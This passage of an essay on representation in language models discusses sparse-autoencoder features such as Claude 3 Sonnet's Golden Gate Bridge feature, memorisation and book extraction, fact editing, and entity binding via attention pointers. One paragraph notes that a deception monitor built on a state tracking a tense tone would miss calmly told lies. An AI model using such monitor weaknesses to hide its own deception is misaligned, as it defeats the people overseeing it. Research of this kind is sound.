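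One safeguard is to make the smallest change that works and compare its effect with the effects of random changes of the same size. Another is to copy in a state that the model formed while processing a different sentence. The model produces such a state by itself, though perhaps never in the new context. But researchers can draw conclusions about content from the swap only if they assume that the copied state correctly represented its original sentence, which is part of what the experiment is meant to test.

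### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known candidate for a representation in a language model comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic released in March 2024. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained a second, much simpler network on the activations in the middle of the model. This network, a sparse autoencoder, approximates each activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ as a sum of fixed directions $\mathbf{d}_i$:

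$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant vector, and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is how strongly feature $i$ is active. Training penalises both poor approximation and high total activity. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. One of its features responds to the Golden Gate Bridge.

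**Sensitivity.** The feature should respond whenever the bridge comes up. The researchers took the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek, and this feature had the highest average activation of any feature in every example. It also responds to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder's training data contained only text. *Scaling Monosemanticity* describes these results as only a basic check, because the researchers had no rigorous way to measure how often the feature misses a mention.

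**Specificity.** A feature that represents the Golden Gate Bridge should also respond to little else. Claude 3 Opus, another Anthropic model, graded about 1,000 of the feature's activations by how well the text fit the label, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean fit). The strongest activations were essentially all on references to the bridge. Weaker ones included other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and other monuments. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a LessWrong post, objects that the median text that activates the feature is graded irrelevant, so the label describes the feature's strongest activations rather than its typical ones.

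Templeton and colleagues expect very weak activations to mean little, and note that the strongest ones affect the model's behaviour most. That is a fair reply, but it narrows the claim to strong activity in this direction, where the evidence supports the label. There is much less evidence about what weak activity represents, if anything.

When asked about its physical form, the model usually answered that it had none. The researchers then fixed the feature at ten times its highest normal value, and the model answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge." They had chosen the feature's label from texts that activate it, and the label correctly predicted what would happen in a conversation where the feature is normally inactive. A feature that merely correlated with the bridge and had no effect on later layers wouldn't have changed the answer.

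Still, amplifying a state to ten times its maximum puts the model in a condition it never enters by itself. Amplification also can't show whether the state is about the bridge or just makes words like "Golden Gate" and "suspension cables" more likely, since either would make the model keep mentioning bridges.

Harding's test for use requires the opposite experiment, in which researchers would suppress the feature, ask the model which orange bridge stands in San Francisco, and check whether it can no longer answer but can still name the Brooklyn Bridge. Evidence from both kinds of experiment exists for another feature in the same model, which responds to mistakes in computer code. Amplifying it made the model produce an error message for correct code, and a commenter on the LessWrong post points out that suppressing it made the model treat faulty code as correct.

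The model produced "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" because experimenters forced the feature on. We can call this a misrepresentation if we already accept that the feature represents the bridge, but the output gives us no independent reason to accept that.

A better case would be an error that the model makes without intervention. Lisbon has a red suspension bridge that looks a lot like the Golden Gate. Suppose the feature became strongly active on a description of the Lisbon bridge, and the model said the bridge was in California. If turning the feature down led the model to answer "Lisbon", this would meet Harding's condition for misrepresentation.

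Even then, someone could reply that the feature made no mistake, because it really represents red suspension bridges. *Use and usability* discusses the same difficulty with faces. If a brain area responds both to faces and to objects that look like faces, we can call the second response an error only if we assume the area's job is to detect faces. We can't determine a feature's job from its activations alone, but we could try to infer it from what training selected the feature for, as teleosemantic theories do.

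Yetman concludes that the feature appears to meet all four of his conditions. At high levels of activity it clearly carries information about the bridge, and later layers can clearly exploit it. The feature probably also helps cause ordinary answers about the bridge, but amplification is only indirect evidence of this, so the feature only partly meets Harding's criterion of use. Her third criterion requires only that misrepresentation be possible, which seems plausible, but amplification doesn't establish it.

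### Features or neurons?

A claim that a network represents something must also identify the vehicle, the part of the network that carries the content. Anthropic's demo announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, describes the bridge feature as a specific combination of neurons, the network's individual units. But the autoencoder picked out this combination, and autoencoders of different sizes divide the same activations differently. The LessWrong post looked for 22 safety-related features from a smaller autoencoder on the list for the largest one and found only 7 in some form. The published lists may be incomplete, as a reader objected, so the true overlap could be higher.

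Researchers first turned to learned features because many neurons respond to several unrelated things, but in 2026 some returned to neurons. Transcoders are similar to sparse autoencoders, but they imitate what a layer does to its input. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) finds that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". Retraining the same tool from a different random start can also change its features, mostly those that don't line up with neurons. On standard tests, however, learned features are still easier to interpret than neurons.

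The vehicle of a representation, meaning the state that carries the content, has to be something the model itself uses. A neuron is certainly part of the model, but a learned feature could be partly a product of the tool that found it. That worry is smaller if the feature lines up with a neuron or keeps appearing in separate training runs. But a combination of neurons can also be a vehicle if later layers respond to it, and being a single neuron doesn't give a state content.

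Choosing the right kind of unit also doesn't settle how to label it. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) show that finding the best unit for a concept and finding the best concept for a unit can give different answers. The unit that best picks out texts about the bridge might be better labelled "San Francisco landmarks" when judged by everything that activates it.

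### Does interpretability need a theory of content?

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers can't avoid philosophical questions about representation. The word "feature" sometimes means a direction in the network (the vehicle) and sometimes the thing in the world that activates it (the content), so a claim to have found a feature may be about either. Researchers also need a theory of what makes a state represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. Williams and colleagues expect different ways of dividing up a network to suit different purposes, much as biologists study both organs and cells, and they don't think philosophy will reveal one true way.

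An engineer might reply that working criteria are enough. Anthropic could make a chatbot talk constantly about a bridge without deciding what makes an internal state represent a bridge. Harding sets aside how a model's states connect to the world by stipulating the task and judging representation relative to it. She suggests that practitioners could treat her criteria as "crudely necessary and sufficient" in many experiments, although philosophers still disagree about the details.

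This reply seems right when researchers want to control a model under conditions they have tested. It is weaker when they want to rely on a label in new conditions. A state that seems to track deception might instead track the tense tone that usually comes with it, and a monitor built on that state would miss lies told calmly. Solving this problem requires better experiments, which include calm lies and true statements made in a tense tone, but not necessarily philosophy.

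If we know everything that activates a state and everything the state does, but still disagree about which of its responses are mistakes, more experiments won't help. Harding acknowledges that her criteria give little guidance on how to settle on one content, and that if no intervention can separate two properties, there may be no fact about which of them the state represents. Engineers can often work without resolving this. But we need a theory of what determines the feature's content to say whether it misrepresents the bridge in Lisbon or correctly represents it as a red suspension bridge.

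## How much of a model's output is looked up?

Whether a model retrieved an answer is easier to test than what its internal states are about. The purest case of retrieval is Blockhead, an imaginary machine from *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block 1981). Its programmers list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which at least one party always replies sensibly. When an examiner types a sentence A, the machine picks a conversation that begins with A and prints its second sentence, B. When the examiner answers with C, the machine picks a conversation that begins with A, B and C and prints the fourth sentence, and so on. Block holds that this machine would pass any hour-long test but has "the intelligence of a toaster", because a programmer thought of each reply in advance.

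Block estimates that an hour of talk allows $10^{1500}$ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. This didn't trouble him, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence, and a merely possible machine can refute a definition. For real models, though, size settles the matter. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of strings of 20 tokens is

$$50{,}000^{20} \approx 9.5 \times 10^{93}$$

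and 20 tokens make about one sentence. Nearly all of these strings are gibberish, but if only one in $10^{50}$ made sense, there would still be about $10^{44}$ to store.

A language model can store far less than Block's table would contain. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on random strings, which offer nothing to learn except the strings themselves. The models stored about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with 8 billion weights would store about 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size trained on 15 trillion tokens. That leaves about one bit for every 500 tokens, so the model can't store even its own training text.

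This arithmetic rules out a complete table but not a partial one. Block describes a hybrid that combines fewer stored conversations with a "bag of tricks", and a sceptic could say that language models are such hybrids.

### Memorised text

To measure memorisation, researchers usually give a model the first 50 tokens of a passage from its training data and check whether it continues the passage word for word. A match alone doesn't prove memorisation, because some continuations are easy to predict. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that data and 5,000 from entries dated after it ended. The model produced the next 10 tokens correctly for 7.54% of the training passages and about 1.84% of the newer ones, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation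 could be prediction rather than recall. For the next 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% for the training passages and at most 0.04% for the newer ones. The one supposedly new passage that the model completed turned out to be in the training data.

Averages like these hide large differences between texts. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from a collection of books in its training data. But 90.89% of the first Harry Potter novel lay in 50-token stretches that the model had at least a 1% chance of reproducing exactly when given the 50 tokens before. For *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous novel, the figure was 0.38%. Starting from only the opening words of the Harry Potter novel, the researchers extracted nearly the whole book.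 *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports extracting the same novel and *1984* almost word for word from a commercial chatbot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Repetition in the training data probably explains much of the difference between Harry Potter and *Sandman Slim*, since *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) lists duplicates among the known causes of memorisation.

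A model can also store text that it would almost never output. Cooper and colleagues (2026) count a passage as memorised if the model gives it a higher probability than any passage in a newer book by the same author. They first remove older quotations from the newer book. By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B has memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but it would reliably reproduce only 12.3% of the book word for word within 100,000 attempts.

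These percentages are shares of the training text, not of what models write. Users rarely prompt a chatbot with 50 tokens of an encyclopedia article and ask for the rest, so we can't conclude that 0.74% of its answers are copies. But models don't reproduce most training passages verbatim even when researchers supply the opening, so it's unlikely that most ordinary answers are copies.

### Word statistics and copying

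A model could also rely on much shorter stored patterns, such as counts of n-grams, which are runs of n words. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) tested how well three measures explain the predictions of larger models, with up to 12 billion weights, on sentences from outside their training data: how frequent a word is, how often it follows the four words before it, and how similar its meaning is to that of the surrounding words. Except at the very start of training, these measures together always explained at least half of the variation in the models' log probabilities. The share reached 98% in some models, but only early in training, and later fell the most in the largest models.

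"Explained" has only its statistical sense here. Any good predictor of English will partly agree with n-gram counts, because English text does too. Better evidence that models store such patterns comes from inside the networks. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, found 5,351 neurons in the model OPT-66B that each respond to a few tokens, usually variants of one word, whatever the context. One responds to "weather" and raises the scores of "patterns" and "conditions" while lowering that of "weather" itself. Other stored patterns depend on context. Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, describe neurons that continue common German n-grams only when a separate neuron that responds to German text is active.

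Models also copy from the prompt. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the score of the token that followed it. If a prompt contains "waxwing", which the model splits into "w", "ax" and "wing", then at the next "w" the head raises the score of "ax". This is also retrieval, but from the prompt rather than from the model's weights, and it works equally well for nonsense.

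Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found a second kind of induction head that copies the meanings of whole words. When they disabled the heads that copy single tokens, Llama-2-7b could no longer copy nonsense but could still translate lists of words. Disabling the heads that copy meanings made the model worse at translating and at producing synonyms and antonyms, but left literal copying intact. When they disabled 32 of the token-copying heads and asked the model to copy a sentence that began "I have reread, not without pleasure, my comments to his lines", it wrote "I have reread my comments on his lines". The model changed the wording but kept most of the sense, whereas we would expect gaps or garbled words if it could only copy strings.

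### From "Eiffel Tower" to "Paris"

Nobody can work out from general principles where the Eiffel Tower stands, so any system that answers correctly without being told must have stored something. The usual account of where a model stores it begins with the feed-forward layers. Apart from a constant, we can rewrite the formula for such a layer as

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_i \max(0,\; x \cdot k_i + b_i)\, v_i$$

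where $x$ is the vector that enters the layer. Each $k_i$ acts as a key. If $x$ matches it well enough, the layer adds the corresponding value $v_i$ to the stream, in proportion to the match. In an idealised example from Beckmann and Queloz, the key responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, and the value is a mixture of directions for "San Francisco", "completed in 1937" and "designed by Joseph Strauss". As with attention, the result is a blend, because the layer can match thousands of keys at once.

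In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2021) proposed that these layers store keys, which respond to patterns in the input, and values, which favour particular next tokens. They took 160 keys from a 16-layer model and showed people the texts that activated each key most. People found at least one recognisable pattern for every key, mostly shared words in the lower layers and shared topics in the upper ones. Even in the upper layers, a value's most favoured token matched the next word of the text that most activated its key only about 3.5% of the time, though this is far above chance. Voita and colleagues also found neurons that don't fit this account, because they respond to a token's position regardless of what the text says.

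In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tested which of these layers matter for a fact by adding noise to the subject and then restoring one state at a time. They tested about 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state at the subject's last token ("Tower" in our example), around layer 15, brought back 8.7 points. At that token, restoring the feed-forward output had a much larger effect than restoring the attention output.

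They then rewrote facts. To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, they took the activation $k_*$ that "Eiffel Tower" produces inside one feed-forward layer and searched for an output $v_*$ that would make the model answer "Rome". Then they changed the layer's second matrix $W$ to

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

where $C$ summarises the activations that the layer receives on ordinary text. If we multiply $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$, everything except $v_*$ cancels, so the layer now gives the new output for the tower. The factor $C^{-1}$ keeps the change small for other inputs. The edited model placed the tower in Rome.

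Later work weakened the conclusion many readers drew from this result, that the researchers had found where the fact was stored. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared the tracing results with the success of edits at different layers and found almost no relation. Edits often worked just as well in layers where tracing gave little sign of the fact. A successful edit may therefore override a fact that is stored in a different layer.

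Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced recall as a process with several steps. They blocked attention between chosen positions, layer by layer, and watched when the answer suffered. Applied to our sentence, their account runs as follows:

1. In the early layers, the vector at "Tower" collects many attributes of the Eiffel Tower, mostly from feed-forward layers and whether or not the sentence asks for them.
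2. Information about the relation, from words like "is in the city of", reaches the last position, "of".
3. In later layers, attention heads at "of" pick out the attribute that fits the relation and carry it over from "Tower".

Beckmann and Queloz count attention heads among the places where recall happens, and some heads store mappings from subjects to attributes in their own weights. Recalling a fact therefore involves more than looking up a single entry. When a prompt contains a false statement, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, recall can compete with copying from the prompt. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (Jin, 2024) summarises experiments that traced this competition and found attention positions that control how strongly recall and copying affect the answer.

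### A string or a link?

Experiments that edited facts in GPT-2 XL gave results that are hard to explain if the model stored only strings, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of Paris". Editing a stored string should affect only sentences worded in nearly the same way, while editing a stored link between the tower and the city should also affect other wordings. Meng and colleagues found that after an edit, the model preferred the new answer in 96.4% of paraphrased prompts. Answers about similar subjects changed little, with the model preferring the true answer 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit.

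The evidence from other languages is mixed. *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (Qi, Fernández and Bisazza, 2023) tested models on the same facts in many languages. Larger models got more facts right in most languages, but their answers weren't more consistent from one language to another. When the researchers inserted a new fact in English, it carried over only to languages in which the model's answers already tended to match its English ones. If all the languages had shared a single link, the fact would have carried over to all of them. These models seem to have had partly separate links, even though a state like the Golden Gate Bridge feature can respond to many languages.

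The links also run in one direction. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained models on invented facts of the form "A is B", such as that a certain person is the composer of a certain piece of music. When asked who composed the piece, the models almost never gave the right name, and they assigned it no higher probability than a random name. GPT-4 showed the same weakness with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. The key-value account can explain this, because a key that matches the composer's name doesn't match a prompt that mentions only the piece.

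The models easily inferred "B is A" when "A is B" was in the prompt, so their failure without it doesn't show that they never grasped the fact. Their difficulty was in recalling a fact learned as "A is B" when given B. People have a milder form of this difficulty, for example when they try to say the alphabet backwards. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) largely removed the problem on their tests by also training models on text in reverse order, with names kept intact.

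A harder test is whether an edit also changes the facts that follow from it. If the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, for example, it is in Italy and far from the Louvre. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, made about 5,000 edits and checked facts that should have changed as a result. The usual editing methods, including the one that moved the tower, often left these facts unchanged. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. This suggests that the models could often infer the consequences of a new fact, but had also stored many consequences of the old fact separately, so a single edit left them in conflict with the new one.

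The experiments suggest that these models stored facts as links from a subject to an attribute, which are more general than stored strings but less general than full records of the facts. A link survives a change of wording, but it runs in one direction, partly depends on the language, and can stay the same when related facts change. The models tested are small or old by current standards, and newer ones may connect related facts better.

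### Can a retrieved answer have content?

A sceptic can now make a better case than the Blockhead thought experiment. Millière and Buckner suggest treating the Blockhead view as a null hypothesis, which stands until evidence refutes it. They point out that neural networks can memorise randomly assigned answers to millions of questions. The training text is also so large that it may include a test question and its answer. The sceptic can add that models recite whole novels, that simple word statistics account for half of the variation in their predictions, and that changing one matrix can replace a fact. On this view, an apparently new answer is a blend of stored pieces, and models fail with reversed and implied facts where no suitable piece exists.

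This is a strong case that models retrieve a great deal. But if the stored pieces include associations that hold across many wordings, and attention heads that copy a meaning without its words, then a model's output can be a blend of stored pieces that are not all text.

Block's reason for dismissing his machine also does not apply to everything a model retrieves. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves on to the other. The man's brilliant moves are no evidence of his own intelligence, because he only repeats theirs. A model that recites Harry Potter is likewise repeating someone else's work. This is less clear when a model gives "Paris" as the location of the Eiffel Tower. It owes the fact to people who wrote about the tower, but most of us also learned it from other people. Block allows that a machine could have intelligence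 of its own if its makers gave it ways to learn and solve problems.

His argument is also about intelligence, and a state can have content without being intelligent, as an ordinary memory does. If the model's enriched vector for the tower is about the tower, then the edit that placed the tower in Rome gave the model a false representation. If the vector has only derived content, like an entry in a phone directory, the edit was more like a misprint. The model answers "Rome" in both cases, so we can't determine from the edit which description is right.

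## When a model uses a pointer, what does it point to?

A model can recall where the Eiffel Tower is because many training texts mention it, but a prompt can also contain facts that appear in no training text. For example, a prompt might say "Ann has the cup, Bob has the key. Who has the key?" The same words in a different order would give the key to Ann, so the model has to connect the key with Bob, not just register two people, a cup and a key. Researchers call this binding. Experiments since 2023 suggest that language models do this partly with pointers. A pointer only marks where something is, which raises the question of whether it carries any meaning.

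Here is a pointer in the programming language C:

```
char *owner[] = {"Ann", "Bob"};
char **p = &owner[1];

puts(*p);              // prints Bob
owner[1] = "Carla";
puts(*p);              // prints Carla
```

The sign `&` gives the address of an entry, so `p` holds a number that marks where the computer keeps the second entry of the list (C counts from zero). `*p` dereferences the pointer, meaning the computer goes to that address and fetches whatever is there. After the program overwrites the entry, dereferencing the same pointer gives "Carla".

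Suppose we copy one item from this program into another program, whose list holds "Dave" and "Eve" at the same addresses. The other program will print "Bob" if we copied the name "Bob", and "Eve" if we copied the pointer. Researchers use versions of this test on language models.

### How attention can dereference

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) treats an attention head's query as a pointer, the key that matches it as an address, and the information the head brings back as a payload. In what the paper calls a lookback, the model forms a label for something in the text and copies it to two places. One copy is stored next to the payload as its address, and the other goes to a later token as the pointer. The copies don't have to be identical, as long as they match well after the head multiplies them by its query and key matrices.

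This arrangement suits a system that reads a text before it reads the question. It can label information without working out every answer it might need. In our prompt, the states at "Bob" and "key" would carry matching labels, and the question would make the model search for that label. (Bob's key opens a door and has nothing to do with attention keys.)

### Labels that hold pairs together

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, call such labels binding IDs. They proposed that a model adds a vector for the label to a vector for the word:

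$$Z_{\text{Bob}} = f_E(\text{Bob}) + b_E(1), \qquad Z_{\text{key}} = f_A(\text{key}) + b_A(1)$$

Here $Z$ stands for the activations at a word, $f$ for the part that depends on the word, and $b$ for the part that depends on the pair. The subscripts distinguish entities, such as people, from their attributes. Ann and the cup would both have label 0.

Their main tests used LLaMA 30B, a model with about 30 billion weights, and prompts in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They estimated the difference between the two labels from 500 samples, then used it to swap the labels of the two countries. The share of correct answers fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, because the model now put Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Swapping the labels of the two people had the same effect. Swapping both pairs brought accuracy back to at least 97%, as we would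 expect if the labels only have to match. Random changes of the same size made almost no difference.

The labels also work outside the task they come from. In a task with three people and three countries, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the labels with ones from a task about coloured shapes. The model then got 71% right, compared with 88% for labels from the original task and 33% for guessing. Since the same labels work for both shapes and countries, they probably don't describe either.

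The label might still describe a position. When Feng and Steinhardt changed the model's information about word order so that the two people traded places, the answers barely changed, so the model wasn't finding people by their current place in the text. But the label may record the order in which the pairs first appeared, which *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes as a common finding of later work. The two results are compatible because a label assigned by order of appearance can still work after the position information changes.

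Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model of the two families they tested, but on one question-answering task the model used a different mechanism. Smaller models are less reliable. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) tested three models with about one billion weights on prompts with two people and two cities. Their top prediction was the right city 49%, 79% and 91% of the time. In the most accurate model, a search by attention pattern picked out heads that were not the ones responsible for the answer.

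### Telling a pointer from an answer

Prakash and colleagues ran the copying test on short stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. In one story, beer comes first and coffee second, and the correct answer is "coffee". In a matching story with different drinks, the correct answer is "tea", which comes first. They copied the state at the last token of the tea story into the coffee story, one layer at a time.

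Copying a state from after layer 56 of Llama-3-70B-Instruct made the model answer "tea" in all 80 cases, so that state already contained the answer. Copying a state from layers 34 to 52 consistently made the model answer "beer", which is wrong for both stories and isn't mentioned in the tea story. This makes sense if the state marks the first drink, whatever that drink is.

The model uses two lookbacks to reach the answer. The state at each drink also holds labels for the character and the container. The question supplies matching labels, and the first lookback fetches a label for the drink, which is a position in an order. The second lookback uses this label as a pointer to fetch the information that produces the word "coffee", which is something close to a token.

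Some of the stories state that one character can see what the other does. This statement can change the answer about the watching character's belief from "unknown" to the name of a drink, and Prakash and colleagues traced the change to a third lookback. They think it fetches the label of the character being watched, but they couldn't establish this exactly because the stories have only two characters.

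### Position, name or direct pointer

A label for order isn't the only way to find something. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion weights and found three mechanisms at work together. In their example, the original prompt pairs Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and asks what Tim loves. A second prompt pairs Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and asks what Ann loves. They copied the last token's state from the second prompt into the original, where each kind of information leads to a different answer:

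| What the copied state contains | Answer in the original prompt |
|---|---|
| The position of the pair (second) | jam |
| The name in the question (Ann) | ale |
| A direct pointer to the answer (pie) | pie |
| Nothing that matters | tea |

They call the mechanisms positional, lexical and reflexive. In lists of 20 groups, position almost fully determined the answer at the beginning and end, but it accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. The model's score for the item in group $i$ was roughly

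$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,[i = i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}\,[i = i_R]$$

where $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms pick out. The first term is a bell curve, so it also favours neighbouring groups. Each square bracket is 1 if the equation inside it holds and 0 otherwise, and the weights $w$ come from fitting the formula to data. For one small model, the predictions of the full formula had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's actual probabilities, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Position alone, without the bell curve, reached only 0.44.

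The answer "pie" is ambiguous, because the model would also give it if the copied state contained the word itself. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore replaced "pie" in the second prompt with "cod", which appears nowhere in the original prompt. The state copied at the layer just before retrieval did not make the model answer "cod", but the state copied one layer later did. The earlier state was apparently a pointer whose target was missing from the original prompt, and the later one contained the word itself.

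Our prompt shows why a model needs direct pointers. Information in these models only moves from left to right. "Key" comes after "Bob" in the prompt, so the state at "Bob" can't record that Bob has the key, but the state at "key" can hold a pointer back to "Bob". When the question mentions the key, the model can retrieve that pointer and follow it.

### Do the labels mean anything?

Most of the evidence so far suggests that the labels record little besides order. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) confirmed the split between an object's place and its identity. Their prompts put objects in boxes, swap the contents of two boxes, and ask what is in one of them. In a Gemma model with 9 billion weights, they copied the attention pattern of a small group of heads from a prompt with different pairings. The score of the object at the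 newly selected place rose by 6.79. When only the objects differed between the prompts, the same procedure raised the score of the other prompt's object by 0.26. These heads therefore select an address and don't carry the object. In Llama models, the labels appeared mainly in the attention keys, so the match between pointer and address doesn't describe every model equally well.

In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) found labels with two parts. In a text where Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose comes from Austin and lives in Berlin, the model's internal state at "Berlin" carries one index for the second person, Jose, and another for the second relation, "lives in". Shifting a state in Llama3-8B along the direction that encodes one of these indices changed the model's answer in line with the shifted index.

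They also asked whether the index reflects meaning or only order. Their test texts mentioned four jobs, some that a person held and some that he hated or disliked, and they varied where the text switched from one group to the other. In the part of the activations that holds the indices, jobs with similar relations to the person had similar states, and the boundary between the groups of states moved when the switch moved. So the index seems to contain something about the relation as well as the job's place in the order. But they only compared how similar the states were, which doesn't establish that the model uses the extra information to find the answer.

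A more ambitious proposal is that models combine every word with a role. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, write the state after "the actor will see the chef" roughly as

$$h = f_{\text{actor}} \otimes r_{\text{subj}} + f_{\text{see}} \otimes r_{\text{verb}} + f_{\text{chef}} \otimes r_{\text{obj}}$$

The operation $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other. If we only added the word vectors, "the chef will see the actor" would give the same total as "the actor will see the chef". To find who is seen, we multiply $h$ by a vector $u$ chosen so that $r_{\text{obj}} \cdot u = 1$ and the other two products are 0, which leaves $f_{\text{chef}}$. A linear transformation of this formula explained at least 60% of the variation in the states of three language models. Interventions that Zhang and McCoy computed from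 it had almost exactly the same effects as copying real states.

Zhang and McCoy's results don't show whether the model uses roles such as "object of the verb" or positions such as "second noun", which seem to have less meaning. Zhang and McCoy chose the roles themselves, and in their sentences the subject is always the first noun and the object always the second, so the results would look the same in either case.

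### Does the model fetch more than a token?

The payload might contain as little information as the label. In the drinks test, the model could answer correctly by fetching only the identity of the token "coffee". But Feucht and colleagues found heads that copy a word's meaning without its exact form, which suggests that models can fetch more than a token's identity.

*Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) looks at descriptions that no single word conveys. Its prompts describe eight characters, with four sentences for each that imply a trait such as patience or honesty. A probe on Qwen3-32B could read a character's trait almost perfectly from the full stops in that character's description. It could also read the previous character's trait from the same full stops, using a mostly separate set of directions.

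The model didn't use everything the probe could read. In simpler lists, such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool", Bogdan and Lindsey changed the information about Alice at Bob's tokens. This affected answers about who came after Alice, but not answers about who was tall, which the model took from Alice's own tokens. Researchers could test whether a model fetches a whole description by copying the state of a patient character into another story and checking whether it changes answers about how that character would behave in a queue.

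### From "it is a pointer" to "it has no meaning"

A label that works equally well for countries and shapes, and fetches beer in one story and something else in another, could still have a meaning of its own. The word "today" has a meaning, even though it picks out a different day every day. Philosophers call such words indexicals. David Kaplan distinguished the fixed rule for using an indexical, which he called its character, from what it contributes on a given occasion. The rule for "today" is that it picks out the day on which someone says it, and on a Monday it contributes that Monday.

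A pointer to the second pair works much like "the latter". Its rule stays the same, but what it refers to depends on the context. In our prompt, it refers to Bob. When researchers move the pointer to another story, they get "beer" because the context has changed, so the new answer is not evidence that the pointer lacks content.

Names also point to things without describing them, yet the sentence "Bob has the key" is about Bob and may be false. So being a pointer doesn't rule out having meaning. The comparison with names doesn't prove that a model's pointer has meaning, though, because the variable `p` in the C program also follows a fixed rule in changing contexts, and hardly anyone thinks `p` is about Bob unless a programmer uses it that way.

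Mental files are a closer comparison. On this theory, which François Recanati and other philosophers have developed, a person who thinks about someone keeps a file of claims about them. The file points to whoever the information came from, even if the information is wrong. If you meet a plumber at a party and come away thinking he is a dentist, your file still points to him, but it contains a mistake.

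Language models don't seem to keep all their information about a thing in one place. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), two things in a text each had colours, and researchers tried to read one thing's colours from its token. They could read the other thing's colours there almost as well, and the small difference disappeared within about 16 sentences of filler. The model seems to return to the original sentence when a question comes up, instead of keeping a lasting record. Oh and Demberg likewise found that the model responds to the swap by redirecting the pointer when it reaches the question, instead of rewriting its records. This doesn't rule out mental files, because information stored in several places can still belong to one file if it carries the same label. But most of these experiments give each character only one or two facts, so they can't show whether models collect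 information about an individual as a file should.

A file can also be wrong, and models make binding mistakes even without intervention. Bogdan and Lindsey gave models the text "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks", and asked what one of them prepares or consumes. Several large models often answered incorrectly, although most were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro usually answered correctly. A wrong answer may come from a state that misrepresents who prepares the food, or from a missing binding and a guess, since a model that kept only one binding for each object could still get up to 75% right.

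### A pointer to another symbol

A sceptic can accept the comparison with "today" but object that "today" refers to an actual day, while the model's pointer only leads to another symbol. In the story about drinks, the state at the last token leads to a label, the label leads to the state at "coffee", and that state raises the score of the token "coffee". Every step connects one internal item to another. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, says that representations stand for other entities in the world, but nothing in this chain has to stand for such an entity. The objection resembles Fodor's complaint about compiled programs.

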